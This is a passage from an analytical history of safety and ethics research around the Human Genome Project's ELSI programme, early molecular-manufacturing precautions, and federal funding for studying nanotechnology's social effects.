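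*Splicing Life*, the report on gene therapy, had a definite effect. It distinguished changes to ordinary body cells, which die with the patient, from changes to eggs and sperm, which children would inherit. Hanna credits this distinction with moving the debate away from vague talk of playing God and with heading off legislation. Gore, then in the House, held a hearing on the report. In April 1983 the NIH committee that had come out of Asilomar agreed to review gene therapy, and in 1986 it adopted guidance for researchers who wanted to try it.

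The screening report fared worse. Hanna says it identified the right issues but "languished" for eight years, until scientists found the gene for cystic fibrosis and people started arguing again about testing whole populations. In 1985 Congress created its own bioethics board, whose advisory committee began work on genetics. In 1989 the ethicist LeRoy Walters told the committee that 17 reports on gene therapy already existed and that genetic testing needed the attention more. The committee collapsed in a dispute over abortion before publishing anything.

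For a fair test of the claim, the project should be dated from fiscal year 1988, when the NIH first received money specifically for genome research, rather than from its official start in October 1990. The OTA's study of employers came out about four years before that fiscal year began. Congress paid for the study, which dealt with a danger that the ELSI programme later made a priority. This case therefore contradicts both the claim that no safety work precedes a visible project and the claim that no funded safety work does.

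But most of this early work responded to tests that doctors already used. Sickle-cell screening had shown what could go wrong, and the genome project was expected to produce many more tests of the same general kind. Although the 1983 study came before the genome project, it came fairly late in the history of genetic testing, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than the dates suggest.

The project's main contribution was money. By 1994 the ELSI programme had spent almost $20 million, and Nancy Wexler, the psychologist who chaired its working group, thought it was probably the largest biomedical ethics programme in the world. Its budget was still small compared with spending on the science. Juengst points out that the programme had spent a little over $10 million up to 1993, which matched what one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received in that year alone.

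Dolan and colleagues write that before ELSI there was "virtually no literature" on the social effects of new technologies, apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociology. This seems too strong for genetics, given Walters's 17 reports. Their claim about researchers is better supported. The earlier commissions disbanded after reporting, while thirty years of ELSI grants trained several generations of researchers who could keep working on the subject.

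### Research without a route to policy

Hanna's Institute of Medicine paper on the programme was subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?" She thought the programme supported academic research well. But its founders had also promised to develop policy options, and she found that it had "no authority to affect policy" and no clear way of getting its findings to people who had that authority. A House committee had made much the same complaint in 1992 and recommended a separate advisory commission.

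She also thought academics had set the agenda. Only people who knew how to write grant applications could compete, and the first eight lead researchers, who shared nearly $900,000, were all white men at universities or in science policy. The working group's seven members included nobody from the insurance industry or the disability movement. The group paid little attention to commercial questions, partly because its members assumed other staff were handling them. A dispute over patenting gene fragments then became the project's first policy crisis and contributed to Watson's resignation.

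Hanna's most detailed example was cystic fibrosis. Once scientists had found the gene, doctors could test healthy people for a faulty copy. The ELSI programme invited proposals for trials of this testing in April 1991, and the trials began in 1992. The OTA published a report on the testing that August. By early 1993 the test was much cheaper and more accurate, and most of the argument had died down. Hanna expected the trials to help clinics but to "contribute little to the policy debate".

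Hanna was writing before the results were in. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who both later directed the ELSI programme, report in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that the trials supplied the basis for a 1997 NIH conference on cystic fibrosis screening, and that two medical associations based their practice guidelines on the conference's recommendations. The research was slow, as Hanna said, but it eventually affected what doctors were told to do. Boyer and McEwen also say that the studies critics dismissed as speculative have often proved the most influential. For instance, early work on altering inherited genes looked fanciful in the 1990s and now informs arguments about gene editing.

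Juengst disagreed with Hanna about what the programme was for. He called it an "un-commission", meaning a community of independent researchers who could take a problem to whoever was able to deal with it. His best example concerns families who take part in searches for disease genes. At an ELSI conference in February 1991, scientists and members of patient groups asked whether one relative may recruit another, and whether scientists should disguise a family tree before publishing it. Neither question was on any of the programme's lists. A second meeting in 1992 showed that research teams had each invented their own rules, which conflicted. Federal officials then worked with ELSI researchers on new guidance for the boards that approve human research, and issued it in 1993. A patients' alliance turned the guidance into a brochure for families, and an association of journal editors condemned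 the practice of disguising family trees.

Juengst had run the programme and wanted to defend it, but his account is easy to check because he gives dates and names the bodies involved at each step. Hanna also tells the first part of the story and counts it in the programme's favour. The story bears on the claim that useful work cannot begin before a project, too. Geneticists had been doing family studies for at least twenty years. To discover that their rules conflicted, they needed funding to meet and compare notes, but nothing from the genome project itself. If the same money had been available in 1980, they could probably have found the problem then.

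### The working group's end

Hanna wanted the working group to be larger, better staffed and more willing to make recommendations, while Juengst thought it should bring researchers and officials together and leave policy to others. Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, made some of the changes Hanna wanted. He enlarged the group and took money from his new in-house laboratories to pay for two staff positions.

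This arrangement lasted about three years. Andrews took over from Wexler as chair in 1995, and early in 1996 Collins vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in February, complaining that the genome centre was interfering in the group's budget and public statements. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had limits "because it is not a free-standing commission". The sociologist Troy Duster replaced her temporarily and urged that the group become independent. He called it absurd to spend 95 percent on the science and 5 percent on its social consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?"

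On 30 April Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to evaluate the programme. In December the committee reported that the group's mandate was "too broad to be satisfied by any single body". It proposed a smaller committee to oversee research grants and a separate policy committee under the health secretary. The group's remaining members resigned, and by 1997 it no longer existed. Its successors have mostly analysed the grants and advised on priorities.

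Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning. That is unlikely to be the whole story, because Collins appointed the committee within three months of Andrews's resignation. Dolan and colleagues offer two interpretations without choosing between them. In the hostile one, Collins used the evaluation to get rid of a group he couldn't control. In the friendlier one, he moved the group's policy work to more suitable bodies. The friendlier version has some support, because the health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998. But Dolan and colleagues add that few of the new bodies were truly independent of NIH priorities.

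### Paying your own critics

People had doubted the programme's independence from the start. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group that grew out of the recombinant DNA controversy, refused to apply for ELSI money to protect its independence. In 1991 a workshop ranked the project's social policy questions. Two of the programme's early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, noted that perhaps the most important question, whether the project should go ahead at all, "received no priority rating". This did not surprise them, because the project was hardly the right body to fund an objective judgement of its own worth, and Juengst agreed.

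Juengst thought that grantees were freer than critics supposed. They proposed their own subjects, other scholars reviewed the proposals, and several grantees wrote critically about the genome project itself. One geneticist called ELSI the only federal science programme he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst's strongest evidence was a proposed sequel, the Human Genome Diversity Project, which would have collected DNA from five hundred isolated indigenous populations. At a workshop in 1993, a historian with ELSI funding accurately predicted that it would provoke political opposition in poorer countries. The NIH and the Department of Energy then held back from it. But a sequel is easier to stop than a project that already has a director and a fifteen-year plan, and no comparable case exists for the genome project itself.

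Dolan and colleagues conclude that national science policy serves the public best when agencies outside the NIH make it. They would keep the research programme, but they want its funders to say clearly who is responsible for turning findings into policy. They also see a subtler pressure than censorship, because NHGRI needs thousands of study volunteers and needs doctors and patients to accept genomic medicine. Research that helps with this may win grants more easily than research that questions it. They do not show that this has happened, and they suggest a new review of the grants to find out. An earlier review, in 2000, found a lack of studies on the broader social implications of genetic knowledge, which is consistent with their suspicion.

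A set-aside is therefore better suited to funding research on how to carry out a project responsibly than on whether to carry it out. It also gives the people it funds a reason to want the project to continue.

### The 2008 law against genetic discrimination

In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. Supporters of the ELSI programme often cite the act as one of its successes. Benowitz says ELSI research on discrimination "helped lead to" the act. Boyer and McEwen write that early conceptual studies provided a foundation for it, and Dolan and colleagues list it among the programme's concrete results.

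None of these writers is disinterested. Boyer and McEwen ran the programme, Benowitz worked for the institute, and the paper by Dolan and colleagues comes partly from a Stanford centre that the programme funds. They may still be right, but they don't show how any particular study led to a clause in the act or a vote in Congress.

The best evidence that the programme influenced policy concerns employment. In 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, to protect people with genetic risks under the new Americans with Disabilities Act. Hanna reported that the commission's final regulations included none of the group's recommendations. But according to Juengst, the request set off three years of argument among the commission, a Senate committee, the Justice Department and ELSI grantees. By April 1995 the commission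 had agreed that the disabilities act covered genetic testing of job applicants. The programme had helped change federal policy on employment, one of the two subjects of the 2008 act, thirteen years before that act passed.

An ELSI task force reported in 1993 that the line between genetic and other medical information was becoming impossible to defend and that policymakers should abandon it. It argued that the only secure protection was health coverage for everybody, at a price that did not depend on past, present or future health. Hillary Clinton used the argument in her public case for health reform, and the task force's recommendations went into the administration's bill, which failed. In the 2008 act, Congress instead chose the kind of law the task force had argued against, one that protects genetic information in particular. The act helps a healthy person with a worrying gene but not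 someone whose worrying test result is unrelated to genes.

An intermediate step came in 1996, when a health insurance law barred insurers from treating a genetic prediction as an existing illness in someone not yet ill. Dolan and colleagues connect this law to the task force's earlier work. But others were also pursuing the issue. The OTA had studied employers in 1983 and returned to the subject in 1991, members of Congress were asking about discrimination by 1990, and the insurers' trade associations had their own task force on genetic testing.

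ELSI research probably gave campaigners and officials better arguments and kept the issue under discussion during the years when no bill passed. The evidence doesn't show that Congress would have failed to act without the research.

### Projects that copied the idea

Other countries quickly copied the programme, and a few copied the fixed percentage. Canada attached a similar programme to its genome effort in 1992, and the European Union began funding such research in 1994. The Dutch government put €189 million into genomics in 2001 and set aside 4 percent for ethical, social and legal studies. Norway's biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes have spent between 2 and 5 percent on such studies. The American nanotechnology programme also borrowed from ELSI.

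The idea spread less well within the United States. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended in 1995 that the other NIH institutes fund similar research. Yet in 2022 Dolan and colleagues wrote that sustained funding for such research made genomics unique among American biosciences. More institutes would presumably have adopted the idea if experience with ELSI had persuaded scientists in general that it was a good use of research money.

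The closest recent descendant of the Human Genome Project's ethics budget is British. In 2025 Wellcome, a large charitable funder of medical research, gave £10 million to the Synthetic Human Genome project, which aims to develop tools for building human DNA from scratch. Wellcome's *Researchers take first steps to creating synthetic human genomes* says the project includes a social science programme called Care-full Synthesis. Joy Zhang of the University of Kent leads the programme, which plans studies in Europe, Africa, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. GSEJ, the Kent research centre that hosts the programme, says it has formal partnerships with civil society organisations and researchers on several continents.

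Wellcome copied the principle of paying for both kinds of work together, but it announced no fixed share and no open competition for grants. Instead, one named team, Zhang's, studies the project from inside. The NIH programme had moved partly in this direction by the early 2000s, when ELSI researchers worked with geneticists on a survey of human genetic variation and helped decide which populations to include and how to consult them. Zhang's team should likewise be able to raise problems while the scientists can still change their plans. But it has less of the protection Juengst valued, which came from independent researchers choosing their own questions.

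Wellcome expects a complete synthetic human genome to take decades, so this research has begun long before most of the possible harms could arise. But it began at the same time as the project, which funds it.

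## Early warnings about molecular manufacturing

In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about molecular manufacturing, which nobody knew how to do. One chapter covered the technology's dangers, and he proposed precautions against them. That year he also helped found an institute to prepare for the technology. No project to build it existed at the time, and none on the scale of the Human Genome Project has appeared since.

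### What Drexler had in mind

Drexler called the technology molecular manufacturing, and later atomically precise manufacturing. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid and react when they happen to meet. Drexler's machines, each far too small to see, would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen places in a chosen order. A data file would specify the product, as it does for a 3D printer. Larger machines would join the tiny parts into bigger ones, and so on up to objects of everyday size. The raw materials could be cheap compounds of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, one of the cell's molecular machines, builds a protein one amino acid at a time.

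In the 1986 book, Drexler called the machines "assemblers" and expected them to build more assemblers. In *Nanosystems*, a 1992 technical book, he calculated that a production system could double its own equipment in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). At that rate, with enough material and energy, a kilogram of machinery would grow to more than a thousand tonnes after twenty doublings, in under two and a half days.

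Such growth would be useful in a factory but could be catastrophic outdoors. Drexler wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario grey goo. Even without runaway machines, fast, cheap factories could produce weapons in great numbers.

### Precautions for machines nobody could build

Novelists wrote about the danger of self-replicators slightly before Drexler did. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, published in 1985, a scientist injects himself with microscopic self-replicators, which escape and remake the rest of humanity. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, count at least 37 science fiction novels about nanotechnology between 1985 and 2000.

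Drexler also proposed safeguards. Researchers would experiment with assemblers only in sealed laboratories. Everyone else would get "limited assemblers", which would make approved products but, according to a later Foresight Institute summary, could not copy themselves.

Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, in 1986. According to MIT Technology Review, they wanted to organise discussion of the technical and social effects of a change they considered inevitable. The institute's *1989*, a retrospective on its first conference, describes a meeting of 150 invited participants. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle spoke there about controlling self-replicating systems, and Arthur Kantrowitz argued for keeping the research open rather than classified. But Drexler began the meeting by warning that the United States "must join in or risk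 being left behind". Foresight wanted the technology developed as well as made safe, so it is hard to say how much of its activity was safety work.

The discussion continued through the 1990s, mostly among Foresight's members. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace the proposed safeguards from Drexler's book through a paper on regulation by David Forrest. In a paper for a Foresight Institute conference, Mark Gubrud argued that assemblers could upset the balance of power so abruptly that countries would rearm and go to war, and that arms control might collapse. Yet when Robert Freitas published a first quantitative study of grey goo in April 2000, he noted that nobody had attempted a systematic assessment of the risk.

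In February 1999, about a dozen people met in Monterey, California, to draft rules for developers of molecular manufacturing. The June 2000 version of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* starts from the principle that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in nature. Designers could ensure this by making each machine depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur naturally, or on instructions broadcast from outside. The drafters also wanted each machine's blueprint encrypted so that any copying error would scramble it, which would keep replicators from evolving.

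Foresight modeled its rules on the NIH rules for recombinant DNA, which it cited as evidence that "advance preparations are possible and can be effective". This was a generous reading of the precedent, because the NIH wrote its rules for experiments that biologists could already do and relaxed them as results came in. Foresight was writing for machines that nobody could test, and almost nobody was in a position to adopt its rules. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, could name only one company, Zyvex, that aimed to create assemblers.

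Safety work on molecular manufacturing came before any visible project to develop it, on any reasonable start date for the project, which contradicts the claim that no safety work does so. The earliest such date is probably 1991, when the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small nonprofit described in Foresight Institute material, was formed to develop the technology. Drexler had published his precautions five years earlier. The evidence against the claim about money is weaker. DuPont helped pay for the 1989 conference, but safety was only one of the subjects there, and the guidelines were not binding.

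### Bill Joy and a programme with the same name

In 2000 the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which funds research on almost anything between one and a hundred nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of several atoms. Hardly any of this research aimed at assemblers, but the programme's promoters used similarly grand language, promising "unprecedented control over the material world" in a brochure for the public.

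Within months Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. Joy had spoken at Foresight's 1989 conference. He now argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology shared a danger that earlier technologies lacked, because they could copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He proposed relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

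Drexler had treated self-replication as a manageable problem, but Joy thought nobody could control it. Even so, Joy joined a Foresight workshop in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The drafters included his idea in the guidelines.

Bennett and Sarewitz found that mentions of "nanotechnology" in the popular press rose from 183 in 1999 to 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 by 2003. They think Joy's article may have contributed as much to this rise as the new research money. Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a 2002 thriller about escaped swarms of nanomachines, became a bestseller.

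This was awkward for people trying to promote the field. Mihail Roco, who directed the government programme, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, were both well known for their hostility to Drexler's ideas. Some advocates of nanotechnology replied to Joy that self-replicating machines were impossible. Others replied that nobody could stop the research, so society would have to learn to deal with the results. By 2005, according to Bennett and Sarewitz, scientific criticism had pushed the subject out of most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's effects.

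Bennett and Sarewitz suspected that the attacks persisted because most scientists could not contemplate giving up some lines of research, rather than because of the chemistry. Joy would have a strong case for giving them up if machines could replicate out of control. "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible," they wrote, though they admitted that this was speculation.

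Their conjecture may explain some of the critics' energy, but it does not explain the disbelief well. The *New York Times* reviewer of *Engines of Creation* was already sceptical of molecular manufacturing in 1986, when there was no programme to defend. Scientists who found relinquishment unthinkable could also accept the danger and say that the research was unstoppable, as some did. A simpler explanation is that administrators asking Congress for hundreds of millions of dollars did not want people to associate their field with the end of the world. The critics could also have been right about the chemistry, whatever their motives.

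### The technical objections

Smalley said that Drexler was "in a pretend world where atoms go where you want" because a computer program sends them there. Whether real atoms bond depends on their chemistry and that of their neighbours, so there may be no reactions that produce a structure designed on a computer.

*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), includes Drexler's answer to his critics. He thought they had misunderstood him. He said that building "atom by atom" was an inaccurate popular description, since ordinary chemical processes produce atomically precise results without handling single atoms. He also pointed out that he had said in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could not build some things. But in the same book he had promised that they would build "almost anything that the laws of nature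 allow to exist", so he bears some responsibility for the misunderstanding.

Other critics had narrower doubts. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thought the method would work with only a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, doubted Drexler's preferred route but could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. In that route, soft machines made from biological molecules would eventually build hard, stiff ones. In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy gave this limited weight because the report covered the subject in only two pages and cited very little.

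In 2003 the US Congress ordered the National Research Council to study how feasible it was to manufacture things by molecular self-assembly, and whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed standards or guidelines. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the council's committee found it hard to judge whether Drexler's larger manufacturing systems were feasible. It identified no specific error in his calculations, but to make large objects, the machines would have to work very fast, waste almost no energy and make very few mistakes. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so an error rate of one in a billion would still leave about 5 × 10¹⁶ out of place.

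The committee found the question difficult because experiments had not yet demonstrated many of the key ideas, and the tools to build such machines did not exist. A computer model may show that a structure would be stable, but this "does not tell one how to build it". The committee compared Drexler's work to the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which reached space within sixty years, and to recent studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It concluded that nobody could yet predict how well the machines would perform, and it recommended funding experiments that could connect with the theory.

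In *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), Drexler said that there had been pressure to prevent the review and then to make its conclusion negative, and that the recommendation for more research had disappeared from the executive summary. This is one side's account. If there was such pressure, it did not produce a negative verdict. The panel, drawn from mainstream science and engineering, declined to say that the machines were impossible.

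### Wasted, premature or displaced

The early rules were aimed largely at self-replicating machines, but Drexler later argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing could do without them, in a paper covered by *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). A factory could consist of specialised machines that cannot copy themselves. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, wrote that a machine taken out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket. The main risk would then lie in what people chose to make. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who worked on the paper with him, told Open Philanthropy that other dangers, such as weapons, were more likely than grey goo and would probably arrive first.

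Much of the detail in the 1999 guidelines was therefore premature. The encrypted blueprints and artificial vitamins were precautions for machines that a sensible builder would probably avoid, though somebody might still build them on purpose. The 2004 paper can also count in favour of early work, because it described a safer design before anyone had built the dangerous one. Nobody can say how much credit it deserves while neither design can be built.

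By 2014 Drexler was advising against a large policy effort, which he told Beckstead would be "premature" until experts broadly accepted that the technology was feasible. Beckstead, who had worked with Drexler at Oxford, prepared a review for Open Philanthropy that also suggested policy research might better wait for such a consensus. The people interviewed for the review thought that someone watching the field closely would be extremely unlikely to miss dangerous capabilities approaching, unless a government developed them in secret. Drexler expected such an observer to see nanoscale structures becoming stiffer and machines gaining more moving parts long before the technology matured.

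If they are right, waiting does little harm. But Drexler and Phoenix also thought that a well-funded programme with an agreed plan might succeed within a decade, while the other three experts expected it to take longer. Ten years is enough to write laboratory rules, as the biologists showed, but may not be enough to negotiate arms control for a new class of weapons.

Nearly thirty years of discussion had also produced few technical ideas for making the technology safe, and Drexler knew of no research agenda for doing so. The safeguard he suggested to Open Philanthropy, a factory that could make only a limited range of products and no weapons, closely resembles the limited assembler he described in 1986. There may have been little more to find without working machines to study, or too few people may have been looking. In 2013, Foresight had revenue of $814,135 for all its activities, and the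 Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, reports in its profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that the researcher Ben Snodin estimated about one full-time equivalent person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. The charity thought the subject deserved at least two or three. Nobody seems to have published a newer headcount. Snodin put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 4 to 5 percent, but stressed that this guess was unstable. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, found that the technology was still at an early stage and that older, speculative papers often dominated its literature. There was no large project and the safety effort stayed tiny, which fits the claim that the amount of safety work depends on the size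 of the development project. The effort may also have stayed tiny because most people judged that the machines were unlikely to work.

Drexler's effort matches the checklist in Grace's study better than Asilomar does. The danger was unfamiliar, eminent scientists dismissed it, the argument was complicated, and the expected harm was decades away. Any tally of early action should therefore count the effort as an attempt that has not yet succeeded. It was not clearly wasted, since the technology may still arrive and the effort took few resources.

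The larger programme also displaced work on molecular manufacturing. Academics began to study the social effects of nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy heard that most of their work concerned nanomaterials, which companies were already selling, and little of it concerned molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute also turned to nanomaterials. The 2006 version of its guidelines, released on the day Forrest spoke at a US Senate committee meeting on nanotechnology, covered particles that workers might inhale. The dispute between Drexler and Smalley may also have made other early work harder to defend. Open Philanthropy was told that many researchers who study responsible innovation remember it as a cautionary tale against concentrating on technologies of the distant future.

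## Federal money for studying nanotechnology's effects on society

While Drexler's circle wrote rules for machines that nobody could build, university scholars who study how technology changes society gave nanotechnology almost no attention. They began studying it around 2001, when the US government started to pay for research on its effects. Few episodes support the claim that safety work waits for a visible project so directly, because these scholars had the right training and could have read Drexler's book at any time since 1986, but started only when there was a project to fund them.

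### Counting the scholars

Bennett and Sarewitz showed the delay mainly by counting papers and grants. They searched the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles, for titles containing words that begin with "nano". They found 200 to 400 such papers a year in the late 1980s and 23,015 in 2003. Over roughly the same period, the number of National Science Foundation (NSF) grants with such titles rose from at most a few dozen a year to almost 600. Similar searches of the social science and humanities indexes found little or nothing from the 1990s.

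Bennett and Sarewitz also found that three academic books on technology and society published between 1995 and 1997, one of them by Sarewitz, did not mention nanotechnology. In February 2004 a journal devoted an issue to the social implications of nanotechnology, and its six articles cited hardly any earlier work on the subject. Bennett and Sarewitz concluded that the field "has been created by a federal funding commitment" and had not grown out of the problems nanotechnology posed.

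Word searches like these are crude. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *Research Network Emergence*, searched for social research on nanotechnology in much the same way and had to discard papers on sodium nitrate (NaNO3), an article about Nanook and studies of Tata's Nano car. Such errors inflate a count, so they can't explain why Bennett and Sarewitz found so little, but omissions might. Their searches would miss a scholar who wrote about "molecular manufacturing" or about emerging technologies in general, and most reports by activists. Bennett and Sarewitz did know of one activist, Pat Mooney, whose group had fought genetically modified crops. In 1999 he gave ten pages of a long article to nanotechnology, and his group went on to ask who would profit from it and how it might affect health and the environment.

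The figures for natural science also show an odd jump, from 378 papers in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991. Bennett and Sarewitz attribute it to growing interest from federal funders, but the NSF's first programme devoted to the field opened only in 1991, with about $6 million. Scientists could hardly have won those grants, done the experiments and published the results within the year. A change in the database or a fashion for relabelling existing research seems more likely, and Bennett and Sarewitz also mention the latter.

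A harder problem is that the government's nanotechnology programme, Bill Joy's article and the first grants for social research all came within about two years, so annual counts of papers can't show which of them drew the scholars in. According to *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006), federal agencies were already spending $116 million a year on nanotechnology in 1997, and the scholars had not reacted. Money for developing the technology was apparently not enough to draw them in, and they came when there was money for social research.

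Bennett and Sarewitz also had a stake in their argument. Their employer, Arizona State University, was competing for a federal centre on nanotechnology's effects on society when they wrote, and won one later that year. Their paper argued that scholars in their field had been missing and now had a chance to be useful, which suited the bid. But the claim that these scholars had been missing is unflattering to their own profession, and other evidence is consistent with it. A 2010 analysis, summarised by Youtie and colleagues, found that the first social scientists to write about nanotechnology cited scientists and visionaries more often than one another, as one would expect if there was almost no social science on the subject to cite.

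### A promise copied from the genome project

In January 2000 the Clinton administration set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative. As the National Academies' *A Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* explains, the initiative coordinates agencies such as the NSF and the Department of Energy, which pay for nanotechnology research out of their own budgets. The initiative's "budget" is the sum of what they report spending, which came to $464 million in 2001.

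The initiative's planners promised research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) from the beginning. Bennett and Sarewitz call this a "top-down commitment" because officials were following precedents, above all the Human Genome Project's ethics budget. In September 2000 the NSF held a two-day workshop on societal implications, which Sarewitz attended and thought "ill-focused". The resulting book gave two different reasons for the research. The introduction said the research would help people use the technology "sooner, better, and with greater confidence", while a later chapter expressed the hope that it would help policymakers "make necessary course corrections".

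The evidence supports the claim even if the project began in January 2000, the latest defensible start date, rather than with the NSF's small programme of 1991, because the workshop and the grants still came afterwards. Over the next four years the NSF made a small number of awards, from about $30,000 to $1.7 million each. Their subjects ranged from the history of a microscope to methods of public debate, and Bennett and Sarewitz saw no strategy behind the choice.

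Congress then tried to improve on the genome model. At a House hearing in April 2003, Langdon Winner, a scholar of technology and politics, warned against another ethics programme with no connection to the research or to policy. On 3 December, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. It required agencies to study societal concerns, have their nanotechnology centres work on them, hold regular public discussions and, "insofar as possible", combine this work with the laboratory research. The aides who drafted the act told Bennett and Sarewitz that they knew the genome programme had lacked any such link, and one said that including it was "common sense".

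Fisher and Mahajan thought the integration clause could be a radical change, because as far as they knew no federal programme had ever let research on social questions shape the technical work. But the same act orders agencies to speed up the deployment of nanotechnology, and it doesn't specify which aim takes priority. They thought the clause might be either a new way of doing research or rhetoric to get the technology past a wary public. The House Science Committee gave some reason to suspect rhetoric when it defeated an amendment that would have set aside at least 5 percent of the funding for research on societal and ethical implications. If Congress had spent the full $3.7 billion that the act authorised for 2005 to 2008, the amendment would have guaranteed about $185 million for this research.

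Some of the act's provisions were included because a few legislators or their aides wanted them. Senate aides wanted a national centre partly because the University of South Carolina seemed to have a good chance of winning it, and South Carolina was the home state of their committee's senior Democrat. One representative secured a clause directing the programme to consider artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Another got the public discussions added in return for supporting the bill.

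A second workshop on societal implications opened in Virginia on the day the president signed the act, more than three years after the first. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's report on the workshop described social research on the subject as "still in the very earliest stages".

The NSF opened a competition for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society in August 2004. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010) reports that the agency had planned a single centre costing about $13 million but decided to "split the pot". Arizona State received $6.2 million over five years and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million. Harvard received $1.7 million for a database of nanotechnology researchers and their patents, and South Carolina $1.4 million to study images of nanotechnology. The whole network cost $14.3 million, according to Physics Today's *NSF centers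 to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006). The historian Patrick McCray, who helped to direct the Santa Barbara centre, linked the research to the scale of spending on nanotechnology, telling the magazine that when a country spends a billion dollars a year on something, "maybe you ought to look at it".

### Small shares and large ones

Bennett and Sarewitz estimated that the NSF committed about $10 million to social research in the initiative's first four years. Federal spending on nanotechnology in that time was about $2.7 billion, so the share was 0.37 percent. The genome project's share for social research was 3 to 5 percent, which would have come to between $81 million and $135 million for nanotechnology.

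The comparison is a little unfair because it measures one agency's social research against every agency's laboratory research, and because the initiative had no director who could reserve a share of the whole budget, as Watson had done. If we count only the roughly $750 million the NSF itself spent on nanotechnology, the share rises to 1.3 percent, still less than half of the genome project's lowest figure. The government's totals have also grown slightly since Bennett and Sarewitz wrote. Those in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* add up to $2.9 billion for the four years, which lowers the overall share to 0.34 percent.

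Officials could cite a much higher figure, since their plans for 2006 assigned nearly 8 percent of nanotechnology spending to "societal dimensions". But that category also covered toxicology, school materials and technical training, so the figure is a poor guide to how much went to people studying ethics, law or politics.

| What the money paid for | Period | Amount | Share of federal nanotechnology spending |
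|---|---|---|---|
| Social research funded by the NSF | 2001–2004 | about $10 million | 0.37% |
| All "societal dimensions" | 2006 (planned) | $82 million | 7.8% |
| Toxic effects only | 2006 (planned) | $38.5 million | 3.7% |
| The four-university network, average year | from 2005 | $2.9 million | about 0.2% |
| Toxic effects only | 2012 | $109.9 million | 5.9% |
| Education and social research together | 2012 | $41.9 million | 2.3% |

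Toxicologists were instead asking whether engineered particles harm the environment or the people who inhale or absorb them. *A Matter of Size* concentrated on this work in 2006 and found very little data. Two teams had put carbon nanotubes, extremely thin hollow threads of carbon, into the lungs of mice and rats. Both found toxic effects unlike those of carbon black, an ordinary sooty powder. Toxicologists already knew a good deal about fine particles that nobody makes on purpose, and papers on those outnumbered papers on engineered ones by about 100 to 1. But *A Matter of Size* warned that the older results did not easily apply to engineered particles, because materials designed at that scale behave differently. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, could borrow rules written for tumour viruses.

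By this time a research centre in Washington was compiling a public inventory of consumer products that used nanotechnology. So toxicology lagged behind both the project and the first sales. In 2005 Environmental Defense, a campaign group, had asked the government to spend $100 million a year on studying health and environmental risks. Government spending first exceeded that amount in 2012.

The yearly figures don't fully support the claim that the scale of safety work follows the scale of the project. Spending on toxic effects rose from $48.3 million in 2007 to $115.1 million in 2013, and it kept growing even as total federal spending on nanotechnology fell from a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010 to less than $1.6 billion in 2013. Products already on sale and evidence of harm in laboratory animals probably contributed more to this growth than the size of the initiative did. Funding for education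 and social research was about the same in 2012 as in 2007, with a temporary increase in 2010.

### Too little ethics, then too much

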